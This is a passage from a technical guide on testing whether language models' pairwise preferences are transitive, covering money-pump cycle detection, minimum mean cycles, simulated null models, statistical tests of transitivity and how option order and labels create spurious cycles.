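Conversely, if there is no negative-cost cycle, the algorithm stops with a distance d_i for each item, and d_j ≤ d_i + cost(i, j) for every link. If we define each item's value as v_i = −d_i, the inequality becomes −cost(i, j) ≤ v_j − v_i, where the left side is the premium.

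The proof also shows how to find the values. In the consistent example the distances were 0, −3 and −6, so the algorithm's values are 0, 3 and 6. The values 0, 4 and 7 fit the premiums equally well. Several sets of values can fit when a model demands more to give an item up than it would pay to get it, so the tester shouldn't treat the algorithm's set as the model's true valuation. With log-odds costs, the inequality becomes an equation and the values are the Bradley–Terry scores.

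Kováčová and colleagues prove their result for exchange rates in the same way, using shortest-path lengths as the logarithms of prices. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* cites a counterpart in consumer theory, a theorem that a consumer's purchases allow no money pump exactly when quasi-linear preferences can explain them.

### Running time and simpler methods

Each pass checks every link once, and there are at most as many passes as items, so ten items with 90 links need at most 900 comparisons. A hundred items have 9,900 links and need up to 990,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do in about a second, far less time than it takes to get 9,900 premiums from a language model.

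Faster algorithms exist, but a tester has little reason to use them. Until 2024, Bellman–Ford was the fastest known method for costs that can be any real number. *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time* (Hair, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the running time to nearly proportional to the number of links. *Faster Negative-Weight Shortest Paths and Directed Low-Diameter Decompositions* (2025) describes another fast method, which returns a negative cycle if there is one. Both methods are much harder to program than the five steps above.

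For plain choices, where every cycle is negative, the tester can use a depth-first search, which is simpler than Bellman–Ford. The search follows links from item to item, backing up whenever it runs out of new items to visit. If a link leads to an item still on the current path, the search has found a cycle. *Aligning with Logic* uses this method, which checks each link only once.

Ties complicate the search slightly, because a cycle of tied items has zero total cost. The tester can first group all items that can reach each other through the links. Any link within a group that represents a strict preference then lies on a negative-cost cycle.

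When every pair has a strict winner, checking each set of three items is enough to tell whether a cycle exists, and ten items have only 120 such sets. Counting how many comparisons each item wins is even quicker. The choices fit a ranking if and only if no two items have the same number of wins. For example, if four items have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, the last three form a cycle.

When swaps have prices, checking every set of three items can miss a profitable cycle. Suppose a model pays $1 for each step from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but must be paid $3 to make any other swap. A trader earns $4 each time the model goes around this four-item loop. Any three-item loop uses at most two of the $1 steps and at least one $3 swap, so the trader loses at least $1 on it, and any two-item loop loses at least $2.

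### Loops of two items

Bellman–Ford treats a two-link loop like any other, but the result means something different than it would for a longer loop. Suppose the model pays $5 to swap A for B and then accepts $4 to swap back. The loop costs the trader −5 + 4 = −1, so the trader makes $1 each time around.

This cycle involves only two items, so it can't be a cycle of preferences among items. The model may prefer B to A every time, but it prices the difference inconsistently, treating B as worth at least $5 more than A when it buys B and at most $4 more when it gives B up. The obvious possible causes are how the tester asked about buying and selling, or which item the prompt described as the model's own.

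In a more extreme case, the model pays to switch from A to B and also pays to switch back. Even the direction of its preference then depends on how the tester asks, so a judgement about this pair is not yet good evidence for a cycle involving other items.

### How bad is the cycle?

Bellman–Ford returns a negative-cost cycle, but not necessarily the worst one. Which cycle it finds can depend on the order in which it processes the links. A tester who compares two models by the first cycle found in each may therefore be comparing a bad cycle in one with a mild cycle in the other.

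The most natural measure of the worst case is the largest loss on a single cycle that visits no item twice. If repeats were allowed, there would be no largest loss, because the trader could always go round again. This measure is hard to compute for large graphs. Suppose some links cost −1 and all the others have a large positive cost. A cycle with a total cost of −n exists only if the −1 links include a cycle through all n items. Deciding whether they do is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every large graph. With ten items, though, a computer can check all 1.1 million cycles.

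For larger sets, the tester can calculate an upper bound on the loss from the worst single loop. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* defines a consumer's total money pump as the most that a trader could earn by rearranging all of the consumer's purchases. In a preference graph, the tester can do the equivalent by assigning each item a successor, which may be the item itself at no cost, so that every item is the successor of exactly one item. Any such assignment splits into separate loops, and standard methods quickly find the assignment with the lowest total cost. The combined loss on that assignment's loops is the upper bound.

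### The minimum mean cycle

The lowest average cost per link of any loop is a measure that is easy to compute exactly. The loop with this average is called the minimum mean cycle. The only negative loop in the example has a total cost of −1 over three links, so its average is −1/3.

The size of the average is the fee per swap at which the trader would break even. A fee of 33⅓ cents adds exactly $1 to the cost of the three-swap loop, and any higher fee makes the pump unprofitable. The average also gives the extra amount the model would have to demand on every swap to protect itself. *Faster Parametric Shortest Path and Minimum Balance Algorithms* describes a way to calculate the minimum mean by the same reasoning, shifting every cost by the same amount until the cheapest loop costs exactly zero.

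A positive minimum mean is a safety margin. In the consistent example, every loop costs an average of $1 per link, so the model could be almost $1 more generous on every swap without becoming exploitable.

Karp (1978) found a method that takes about as long as Bellman–Ford. Choose a starting item that can reach all the others. Let F_k(v) be the lowest cost of a route from the start to item v with exactly k links, where the route may repeat items. The minimum mean is then

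min over v of max over k of (F_n(v) − F_k(v)) / (n − k),

with k running from 0 to n − 1. Starting from A in the example, the values of F are as follows, where a dash means that no route of that length exists.

| Links in route | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

For item A, the formula takes the larger of (−1 − 0) / 3 = −1/3 and (−1 − 1) / 1 = −2, which is −1/3. The larger value is 1/2 for B and 3 for C. The smallest of the three results, −1/3, matches the average for the loop found earlier. To recover the loop, the tester traces the cheapest three-link route back from A. *Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025) does this by recording a predecessor at each step, much as Bellman–Ford does.

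Subtracting a constant from every cost lowers both the minimum mean and the formula's result by that constant, so Karp only has to prove the formula for a graph whose minimum mean is zero. Such a graph has no negative loop, so a lowest-cost route to any item needs fewer than n links. No route with exactly n links can cost less, so the formula can't give a result below zero. It reaches zero because the graph has a loop whose total cost is zero. A lowest-cost route to that loop can keep going round it, at zero cost per lap, until it has exactly n links, and the item where it stops gives a result of zero.

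An older method needs only the Bellman–Ford program. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) attributes it to Eugene Lawler. The tester guesses a value for the minimum mean, subtracts it from every cost, and searches for a negative cycle. If there is one, the minimum mean is lower than the guess. Otherwise, it is at least as high. Halving the range of possible values after each search soon gives an accurate answer.

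Small errors in the premiums also change the minimum mean only slightly. If every premium is wrong by at most five cents, so is the minimum mean. But it ranks cycles by loss per swap, which may not be what matters. A two-swap cycle that loses $1 has a worse average than a ten-swap cycle that loses $3, although the model loses more per lap in the second. The tester can report both the average and the total loss. For plain choices the minimum mean doesn't help, because every cycle of −1 links has an average of −1.

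### Money pump indices

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures the severity of money pumps as a share of spending, using two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Suppose a household buys one basket of food when a second basket would have been cheaper, and later buys the second when the first would have been cheaper. A trader who bought each basket when it was cheaper, and sold it to the household at the other time, would make a profit. The money pump index divides this profit by the household's spending on the baskets in the cycle.

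Of the 494 households, 396 had at least one such cycle, but most of the losses were small. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that the households were consistent and the cycles came from errors in the recorded prices.

A language model's index could be its loss on a loop divided by the total it pays going around the loop. In the A, B, C example, the model pays $5 and loses $1 of it, so its index is 20%. This lets us compare loops over mugs with loops over apartments, where a $1 loss would be trivial.

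A household may have many cycles, and Echenique and colleagues summarised their indices by the mean and median. With 26 observations per household, there are about 4.4 × 10^25 potential cycles. In a comment on the paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that both the mean and the median are computationally hard to calculate. They proposed the maximum and minimum indices instead, which a computer can find efficiently. The maximum index resembles the minimum mean cycle, but it divides a cycle's loss by its spending rather than by its number of links.

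These indices count a cycle only if the consumer's choices reveal a preference at every step. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* points out that a trader can also profit from cycles that fail this condition. The A, B, C loop is one such cycle, because the model has to be paid to go from C back to A. An index that counts only cycles of preference would give this model a perfect score.

Andrews considers using money pump indices to evaluate language models and notes that they are positive exactly when choices are inconsistent in the sense economists usually test. But the indices can jump when choices change slightly. If one basket in a cycle becomes slightly too expensive to count as a rejected alternative, the whole cycle drops out of the index, including any large losses at its other steps.

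A majority cycle can also have a very negative total cost even when one of its majorities is narrow. For example, the log-odds costs of a cycle with majorities of 99%, 99% and 51% sum to −9.23, compared with −4.16 for a cycle of three 80% majorities. The first cycle is much worse by total cost, but a shift of slightly over one percentage point in the narrow pair would reverse that majority and leave a consistent ranking. The tester should therefore report a cycle's narrowest majority alongside its total cost.

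### The share of sets without a cycle

The measures so far describe the worst cycle or a set of cycles, whereas *Aligning with Logic* measures how widespread cycles are. It samples up to 1,000 random sets of K items from a model's comparisons and reports the share that contain no cycle. For sets of five summaries compared on coherence, GPT-3.5 scored 82.5% and Phi-3-medium 96.2% when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

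A model that chose at random would score about 11.7% on sets of five items. Five items make ten pairs, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of winners, and 5! = 120 of them fit a ranking. On sets of three, the model would score 75%, because six of the eight patterns fit a ranking.

Scores for different set sizes are not comparable. Suppose a model ranks ten items consistently except for one cycle of three items. Only one of the 120 sets of three contains that cycle, so the model scores 99.2%. But 21 of the 252 sets of five contain all three items, so the same answers score 91.7%.

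## Telling a real cycle from random variation in answers

A model with one consistent ranking will still produce cycles if its answers vary randomly, and a search for cycles will find them. Before treating a cycle as evidence of intransitive preferences, the tester needs to know how many cycles such a model would produce with the same number of answers, and how strong those cycles would look.

### How often a consistent chooser produces cycles

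Suppose a chooser ranks A over B over C and picks the better item of each pair with probability q, independently each time. If we ask about each pair once, the answers can form a cycle in two ways. The chooser can get A–B and B–C right and A–C wrong, with probability q²(1 − q), or get A–C right and the other two wrong, with probability q(1 − q)². The total probability of a cycle is therefore q(1 − q).

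If a model ranks three options consistently but picks the higher-ranked option in each pair with independent probability q, asking about each pair once produces a cycle with probability q(1 − q). At q = 0.6, this is 24%. Choosing by coin flip produces a cycle in 25% of triples, so one answer per pair barely distinguishes a weak but consistent preference from no preference.

Taking the majority of several answers helps, but slowly. The table shows what happens when the better item wins 60% of the time.

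| Answers per pair | Majority is right | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% |
| 21 | 83% | 14% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If the better item wins 80% of the time, 21 answers per pair reduce the share of cyclic triples to about 0.1%. Chance cycles therefore come mostly from pairs in which the model chooses each item about half the time. A real model will have some pairs like these and some with a clear favorite. *Voting with the Graph* notes that language models' error rates as judges vary with the difficulty of the question, so a single value of q is only a rough guide.

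### The effect of searching

Twenty items make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the search covers all of them. Suppose the tester collects 20 answers per pair and the better item again wins 60% of the time. The majority is then right for 75.5% of pairs, wrong for 12.8% and tied for 11.7%. Even if the tester ignores every triple with a tie, about 97 of the 1,140 triples (8.5%) will form cycles, although the chooser has a single ranking.

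Some of these cycles will look convincing. In a triple picked in advance, this chooser would produce a cycle with majorities of at least 13 out of 20 on every link only about once in 260 attempts. Among 1,140 triples, the tester should expect about four such cycles, or about 0.5 if every link must reach 14 out of 20.

With log-odds costs, a cutoff of zero would flag almost every model, because any error in the measured rates makes a loop's total cost negative in one direction or the other.

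A chooser with no preferences, whose loops all have a true total of zero, shows what cutoff is needed to allow for chance. With 20 answers per pair, a loop of three items depends on 60 answers. The probability that at least 43 of them point the same way round the loop is about 0.1%, so the tester should expect about one such loop among 1,140 triples. If those 43 answers are spread evenly over the three links, the loop's total is about −2.8, and it looks like a cycle of three 72% majorities. Bellman–Ford also considers longer loops, in which errors on more links can add up, so it may find even lower totals.

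If a model's buying and selling prices match, small random errors in those prices can also produce a negative-cost cycle. If its prices include a small extra charge for each swap, random errors produce such a cycle only when they add up to more than the total extra charge around it.

### Comparing the answers with a simulated consistent chooser

The tester can measure the combined effect of random answers and searching by simulation. Statisticians call the simulated chooser a null model. The procedure has five steps:

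1. Before looking at the results, choose one number to measure how bad the worst cycle is.
2. Fit the consistent model that comes closest to the real answers.
3. Draw new answers from the fitted model, with the same number for each pair as the language model gave.
4. Convert the simulated answers to costs by the same rule, run the same search and record the same number.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times, and count how often the simulated result is at least as bad as the real one.

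If 12 of 1,000 simulations are at least as bad, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1.3%. (Adding one to both counts, which gives 13 out of 1,001, prevents an estimate of exactly zero.)

The simulated data go through the same search as the real data, so the tester doesn't need a separate correction for the number of loops. The simulation also reproduces side effects of the cost rule. For example, with 20 answers per pair, a consistent model that answers unanimously can produce a loop with a total log-odds cost of −3.71, but the data simulated for it will usually contain one too.

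For log-odds and prices, the minimum mean cycle is a suitable measure, unlike the first cycle that Bellman–Ford returns, which depends on the order of the links. For plain choices, the tester can drop every link whose majority is below some level and raise the level until no cycle remains. The highest level at which a cycle remains shows how lopsided the majorities in the strongest cycle are.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, with 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. They compared each model's share of cyclic triples with two null models, a chooser that flips a fair coin and a Bradley–Terry chooser that uses the model's fitted scores. Having fewer cycles than the coin-flipper shows only that a model has some order in its preferences. The Bradley–Terry comparison is needed to test whether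 the model has more cycles than its own ranking would produce by chance.

Jee and Shaw also simulated comparisons of the same pairs, with the same number of answers for each. This was important because they had deliberately asked more often about films with similar scores, which are the most likely to form cycles by chance.

A Bradley–Terry null model assumes a particular curve relating scores to choice rates, so a language model may fail the test because the curve is wrong. Chawla and colleagues avoid this by estimating the curve from the data. They compute each item's average win rate against all the others, then fit a curve in which the choice rate for a pair never falls as the gap between the two averages grows. They then draw 1,000 sets of answers from the fitted rates.

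Assuming only a ranking makes the simulated chooser too decisive. Under this method, the tester finds the ranking that fits best, keeps the observed rate wherever the majority agrees with it, and uses 50% elsewhere. If a coin-flipper happens to pick B over A in 13 of 20 answers, the simulated chooser picks B 65% of the time. The simulations then contain fewer cycles than the coin-flipper really produces, so the test may wrongly show an excess. Bradley–Terry and the fitted curve reduce this problem because they use data from many pairs to estimate each rate.

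Prices are easier to simulate if the tester has averaged the two directions. The items' values cancel around every loop, so the simulated totals depend only on the size of the random errors. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, use this property to set the cutoff for a test of whether one set of values fits all the prices. In their simulations, the test detected inconsistency much more often than a 1940 method that counts cyclic triples. The test can detect inconsistency only if the tester has collected all three comparisons in at least one inconsistent triple.

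### Retesting each cycle on fresh answers

A simulation can show that a model's answers contain stronger cycles than chance would produce, but not which of the flagged cycles are real. The search also favors cycles in which errors happened to point the same way, so it exaggerates their strength. The tester can avoid both problems by asking the questions in each flagged cycle again and judging the cycle only by the new answers.

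For plain choices and log-odds, every link should pass separately. With 100 new answers per link, a link passes at the 5% level if at least 59 favor the expected item. Testing three links doesn't require a stricter level, because if the loop is not a real cycle, at least one link has no true majority in the expected direction, and that link will pass no more than 5% of the time.

If the true rate is 70% on every link, a loop has about a 98% chance of passing this test. If the rate is 60% on every link, the chance is only about 24%. With 300 answers per link and a threshold of 165, the chance at 60% rises to about 90%.

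A tester who checks several loops needs a stricter significance level. With ten loops, dividing 5% by ten gives 0.5%, which raises the threshold from 165 to 173 out of 300. A cycle with three 65% majorities will still almost always pass, but one with three 60% majorities will pass only about half the time.

For prices, the total around the cycle matters, and individual links may have negative premiums. The earlier model loses $1 by paying $3 and $2 and getting $4 back. If its answers for each swap have a standard deviation of $2, the average of 20 answers has a standard error of about $0.45, and the three-swap total has a standard error √3 times as large, or $0.77. The usual one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 standard errors, or $1.27, which is more than the $1 loss, so the true loss could be zero. With 100 answers per swap, the margin falls to $0.57, and the loss is clearly above zero.

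### How many questions to ask

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and the number of triples roughly with the cube. The table gives the number of queries for plain choices or log-odds.

| | 20 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 1,225 |
| Triples | 1,140 | 19,600 |
| Search with 20 answers per pair | 3,800 | 24,500 |
| Search with 100 answers per pair | 19,000 | 122,500 |
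| Retest of ten three-item loops, 300 answers per link | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Testing 20 items with 100 answers per pair and a retest takes 28,000 queries. The test will find nearly all cycles with majorities of 70% or more.

For 50 items, a search with 20 answers per pair and a retest take 33,500 answers in total, but the search will miss more real cycles. If a model picks each item in a three-item cycle over the next 70% of the time, the chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 on all three links is only 22%. At 80%, the chance is 76%. A consistent chooser that picks its preferred item 60% of the time would produce about eight false cycles that meet the same threshold. Retesting ten cycles is therefore a reasonable way to find strong cycles among 50 items, but not weak ones.

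The search takes twice as many queries with stated prices, because the tester must ask about each direction separately. At 20 answers per link, that is 7,600 queries for 20 items and 49,000 for 50.

A tester could ask about every pair a few times and use the remaining queries on close pairs, since easy pairs need fewer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the most probable answers settled quickly under repeated sampling. If the tester divides queries this way, the simulation has to allocate them by the same rule.

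### Why repeating a prompt at temperature zero adds little

These calculations assume that each answer is a new random draw. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt nearly always gives the same answer. Asking 20 times then provides little more information than asking once. A model that gives B a probability of 51% will pick B nearly every time, as will a model that gives it 99%.

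Repeating comparisons at temperature zero is useful only for checking that the setup is deterministic. To check this, Jee and Shaw repeated a sample of comparisons ten times and required that, on average, at least 95% of the answers for a pair match the majority answer for that pair.

A cycle found at temperature zero will recur whenever the tester uses the same prompts, so it is not an accident of sampling. But the model may favor each choice in the cycle with a probability of only 51%, and a small change in wording would then reverse it. To learn how strong the preferences are, the tester has to sample at a higher temperature or read the token probabilities.

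### What token probabilities gain and lose

When Wasson and colleagues read choice rates from the probabilities of the first token, the same prompt gives the same rate every time. This removes sampling error, so the cycles that random sampling produces from a consistent chooser no longer occur. Reading each pair once in each order takes 380 queries for 20 items and 2,450 for 50, a tenth as many as sampling 20 answers per pair.

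The method works only for models whose providers reveal token probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. Some providers reveal only the most probable tokens, such as the top five for GPT-5.2. This truncation mattered little in their study, because the two answer labels together received at least 98.4% of the probability on average in every model.

A more serious limitation is that the method measures preferences before the model does any reasoning. Wasson and colleagues ran all their models with reasoning turned off, and they cite earlier studies in which models reached different conclusions when they could elaborate before answering.

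Exact rates also don't settle how large a majority should count as a preference. Wasson and colleagues test each set of rates twice, requiring every pair to follow a single ranking at least 50% of the time in one test and at least 90% in the other. Each rate describes only one exact prompt, so a retest has to use new wordings or orders instead of new samples.

### Showing that a model is consistent

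A tester may find no significant cycle only because they asked too few questions, so this result doesn't show that a model's preferences are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts by assuming that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere. The tester can conclude that it holds only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

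Even when the observed majorities rank A over B over C, the true rates could still form a cycle if the A–C majority arose by chance, or if the A–B and B–C majorities both did. Toyoda's test measures the evidence against each possibility in every triple and uses the smallest value. To rule out a cycle at the 5% level, that value must exceed 4.23, however many items there are. The top item in each triple must therefore beat the bottom one at least 15 times with 20 answers per pair, or at least 61 times with 100. The other two majorities must also be strong enough when combined.

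Showing that a model's preferences are consistent can require many answers. For ten items with true rates of 60%, the test would confirm transitivity only about 7% of the time with 300 answers per pair and about 80% of the time with 500.

Another approach can report that the evidence is inconclusive. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, asked ten Llama models to choose between gambles, presenting each pair in both orders with ten random seeds, for 20 answers per pair. They then calculated a Bayes factor to compare how well two statistical models predicted the data, one allowing only transitive choice rates and the other allowing any rates. They counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

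### Weak or strong transitivity

Which null model to use depends on what the tester means by consistency. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that weak stochastic transitivity is the same as ordinary transitivity if "at least as good" means "chosen at least half the time". Weak stochastic transitivity is the right condition for finding majority cycles, because every such cycle violates it.

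Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the size of the majorities, so a chooser that judges some items less reliably than others can violate it without changing its ranking.

Suppose someone values hotel A at 2, hotel B at 1 and hotel C at 0, with a new, normally distributed error in each value every time they compare two hotels. A and B have detailed descriptions, so their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. C has a vague description, so its error has a standard deviation of 3. A beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time and A beats C 74% of the time. The strong condition requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, the larger of the other two rates, so this person fails it. But their underlying ranking is always A, B, C, and the hotel they choose most often in each pair is the one ranked higher.

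A moderate condition requires the rate at which A beats C to exceed the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three are equal. The hotel example satisfies it, since 74% is more than 63%.

The strong condition is useful for anyone planning to fit Bradley–Terry scores, because any violation means the scores will misrepresent some of the rates. But a violation is weak evidence of a cycle. Chawla and colleagues use the condition in their study of seven open models, and limit their conclusion to choosers whose errors have the same distribution for every item. A language model that knows some cities or isotopes better than others may not meet that requirement.

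### The dispute over human preferences

Psychologists have faced the same problem since 1969, when Amos Tversky published *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky asked eight people to choose between five gambles, two at a time, 20 times per pair. Gambles with larger prizes had slightly lower chances of winning. Tversky concluded from the majority choice in each pair that people could have intransitive preferences, and hundreds of later papers cited the result.

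*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reviewed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that the evidence for intransitive preferences was unconvincing. Tversky had selected his eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices. Other researchers had tested each pair separately, which raises the chance of a false positive somewhere in the loop, or had looked at only one of many possible cycles. When people are nearly indifferent and choose each item about half the time, small samples can produce false cycles very often.

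Even studies that tested all the pairs together could use the wrong significance cutoff. Standard tables don't apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities, such as "at least half the time", and the best-fitting rates lie at the limit. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one of Tversky's violations statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted fewer than 25 citations of that correction in 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's paper.

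They also object to counting cycles. Suppose someone choosing between numbers from 0 to 101 always prefers the larger one, except that they prefer 0 to 2. This creates one cyclic triple. If the exception is that they prefer 0 to 101, it creates 100 cyclic triples. In both cases, reversing a single choice would restore a perfect ranking. A tester who counts the cyclic triples in a language model's answers could mistake one odd comparison for widespread inconsistency.

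To collect better data, Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students, without selecting them for intransitivity, and added two new sets of gambles. Their test allowed for a person switching between several consistent rankings. Only two of the 54 sets of choices differed significantly from what such a person would produce, and both came from the same student. A 5% false-positive rate would account for two or three. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 76.6% of 1,000 simulated choosers whose choices no mixture of rankings could explain.

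The warning against selecting participants also applies to language models, since trying many models or prompts and reporting only those that produce cycles has the same effect. Independent answers are easier to get from a model than from people. A tester can start a new conversation for every question, whereas Regenwetter and colleagues had to insert unrelated gambles so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

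### A stricter criterion based on response times

Even with unlimited data, the option chosen most often can have the lower average value. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) show in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that this can happen when the random error is lopsided. Suppose A is better than C by 8 points in a third of trials and worse by 1 point in the rest. A is better by 2 points on average, but the chooser picks C in two-thirds of trials. Weak stochastic transitivity can therefore fail even when the average values form a consistent ranking.

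Their remedy uses response times, because people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the example, choices of A would be rare but quick, and choices of C common but slow. A preference for C over A counts only if, at every moment after the question appears, at least as many trials have ended in C as in A. The majority for C fails this test because the quick choices of A come first. If every preference in a cycle passes, no model with a transitive ranking can explain the data, whatever the distribution of its random errors, as long as the errors average zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices.

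Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the criterion to two earlier experiments in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between lotteries. On average, it confirmed 19% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest could be noise or real cycles. Among the loops for which the criterion settled every pair, 19% and 14% were cycles, respectively. Some people's preferences therefore seem to be intransitive, but majority choices alone are a poor way to identify them.

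The response-time criterion doesn't transfer easily to language models. A model that answers with a single token does about the same amount of computation for an easy pair as for a hard one, and the delay a user sees depends largely on how busy the servers are. For a model that reasons first, the length of the reasoning might replace response time, but the tester would have to show that shorter reasoning reliably goes with stronger preferences.

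## How option order, wording and forced answers create or hide cycles

Collecting more answers reduces random error, but not an error that recurs every time the tester asks. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. The tester shows it A and B, then B and C, then C and A. The model picks A, then B, then C, so it appears to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the tester lists the last pair as A and C instead, the model picks A, and its answers fit the ranking A, B, C. Repeating either set of questions would give the same answers every time, so neither the false cycle nor the false ranking would look like random error.

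With more items, the result depends on how the tester arranges the pairs. If every pair follows the order of a master list, the model's choices reproduce that list. If the tester picks an order at random for each pair and then keeps it, about 25% of triples will form cycles, the same share as for a model that chooses at random, but every majority will be unanimous.

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked 59 versions of language models to choose among options with no content, such as the labels ZK, MP, RV and QT. With those four labels, Grok 3 behaved exactly this way, picking the first one listed in all 50 of its answers. Of 711 combinations of model and task, 266 showed an unusually high rate of first choices and 211 an unusually low one.

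### Showing every pair in both orders

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each pair equally often in both orders. A model that always picks the first option then splits evenly on all three pairs, so both the false cycle and the false ranking disappear.

But a model that picks at random can also produce an even split, and the pooled rate doesn't show which kind of model produced it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, describes a way to tell them apart. Suppose a model's answers are independent and it picks B with probability p in either order. Its reversal rate, the chance that it picks different items in the two orders, is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. If the model instead ignores the items and picks the first position with probability q, it reverses whenever it picks the same position twice. Its reversal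 rate is then q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A rate well above 50% therefore indicates that the model is following position. By this method, *Who Judges Matters* estimates that Gemma followed the first position in about 88% of its choices. Llama and Qwen had reversal rates below 50%, which could reflect either noise or a milder order effect.

Counterbalancing can also make a real preference look weaker than it is if we average the choice rates from the two orders. Averaging the log-odds instead removes the order effect. Suppose the model's log-odds for B over A would be v without an order effect, and that listing an option first raises its log-odds by b. The log-odds for B are then v + b when B comes first and v − b when it comes second, so their average is v. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses this correction.

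For example, suppose a consistent model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, and adds 3 to whichever option comes first. It picks B over A 98.2% of the time when B comes first and 11.9% when B comes second. The average is 55.1%, which gives log-odds of 0.203 instead of 1. The result for C over B is the same. For C over A, the average is 63.1%, which gives log-odds of 0.537 instead of 2. The loop from A to C to B and back to A then costs −0.537 + 0.203 + 0.203 = −0.131, so the search flags it even though the model's scores are consistent. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, instead of the probabilities, gives a cost of −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. Using only the majority choice for each pair also avoids the problem, because the majority still favors the option with the higher score.

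### Order effects that vary by pair

Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the boost from coming first if both items in a pair get the same boost, even when the boost varies from pair to pair. If the two items get different boosts, half the difference remains in the average.

Suppose A, B and C are equally good, but A gains 2 in log-odds from coming first against B, as does B against C and C against A. The other item in each pair gains nothing from coming first. Averaging over both orders gives log-odds of 1 (a 73% majority) for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the cycle survives counterbalancing. Separating the orders shows that position causes it, because each winner gets 88% of the choices when it comes first and only 50% when it comes second. If A instead gained the same extra amount against every rival, the error would raise A's score and could not cause a cycle.

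Order effects vary by pair. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured how often seven open models picked the same position in both orders, meaning that position alone decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those between portfolios that the model should have valued equally. The direction of the effect can also depend on the pairs. Qwen 3 8B favored the first option on average in one set of portfolio pairs and the second option in another. When four models were asked to reason before answering, the preference for the first option grew in three and reversed in the fourth.

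A model can reverse many of its choices when the options swap places, even if its average order effect is close to zero. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) ran political-science comparisons in both orders on a model called JEV. In one study, JEV tended to favor the second option and reversed its choice on 8.8% of pairs. In another, it had almost no average preference for either position but still reversed on 8.5%. Repeating 493 identical requests changed only 1.4% of the winners, so most of the reversals came from the order.

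*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines ways to correct for order effects in multiple-choice questions. Correcting for a model's general preference for certain answer letters stopped some answers from changing with the order of the options but made others start changing. Combining each ordering with its reverse made most of these answers stable, but about two in five of those were wrong. The model may get some of those questions wrong in any order, but a stable answer after combining the orderings is not necessarily the one the model would give without an order effect.

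A cautious tester treats a pair as unresolved if its winner changes with the order of the options. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did something similar in one of the main country-comparison tests in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, keeping only the decisions that agreed in both orders, about 80% of the total.

### Option labels

A model can also favor a label wherever it appears. In Satla and Nagaraj's test with the four meaningless labels, a version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, even though RV's position in the list changed.

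If an item has the same label in every question, a favored label acts like extra value for that item, which can change the ranking but can't create a cycle. Cycles become possible when the labels change from pair to pair. Suppose a model always picks the option labeled RV over the one labeled ZK. If the tester gives the RV label to A when comparing A with B, to B when comparing B with C, and to C when comparing C with A, the model appears to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

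When the first option is always "A" and the second always "B", swapping the items also swaps their labels, so showing both orders counterbalances position and label effects together. Measuring the two effects separately takes four versions of each question, with each item in each position under each label. Chawla and colleagues show both orders equally often and draw the label letters at random. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead repeats every experiment under seven labeling schemes, including numerals, number words and a pair of symbols.

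Labels can affect answers even when the options have content. Satla and Nagaraj gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions and measured how many more answers changed when the options were relabeled or reordered than when the prompt was repeated. Among 18 versions run at a temperature of zero, relabeling changed 6.7 more answers per hundred and reordering changed 8.2 more. Among ten newer versions, the figures were 11.8 and 16.6. Among 13 versions run without a temperature setting, both were below one. The groups contained different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether temperature explains the gap.

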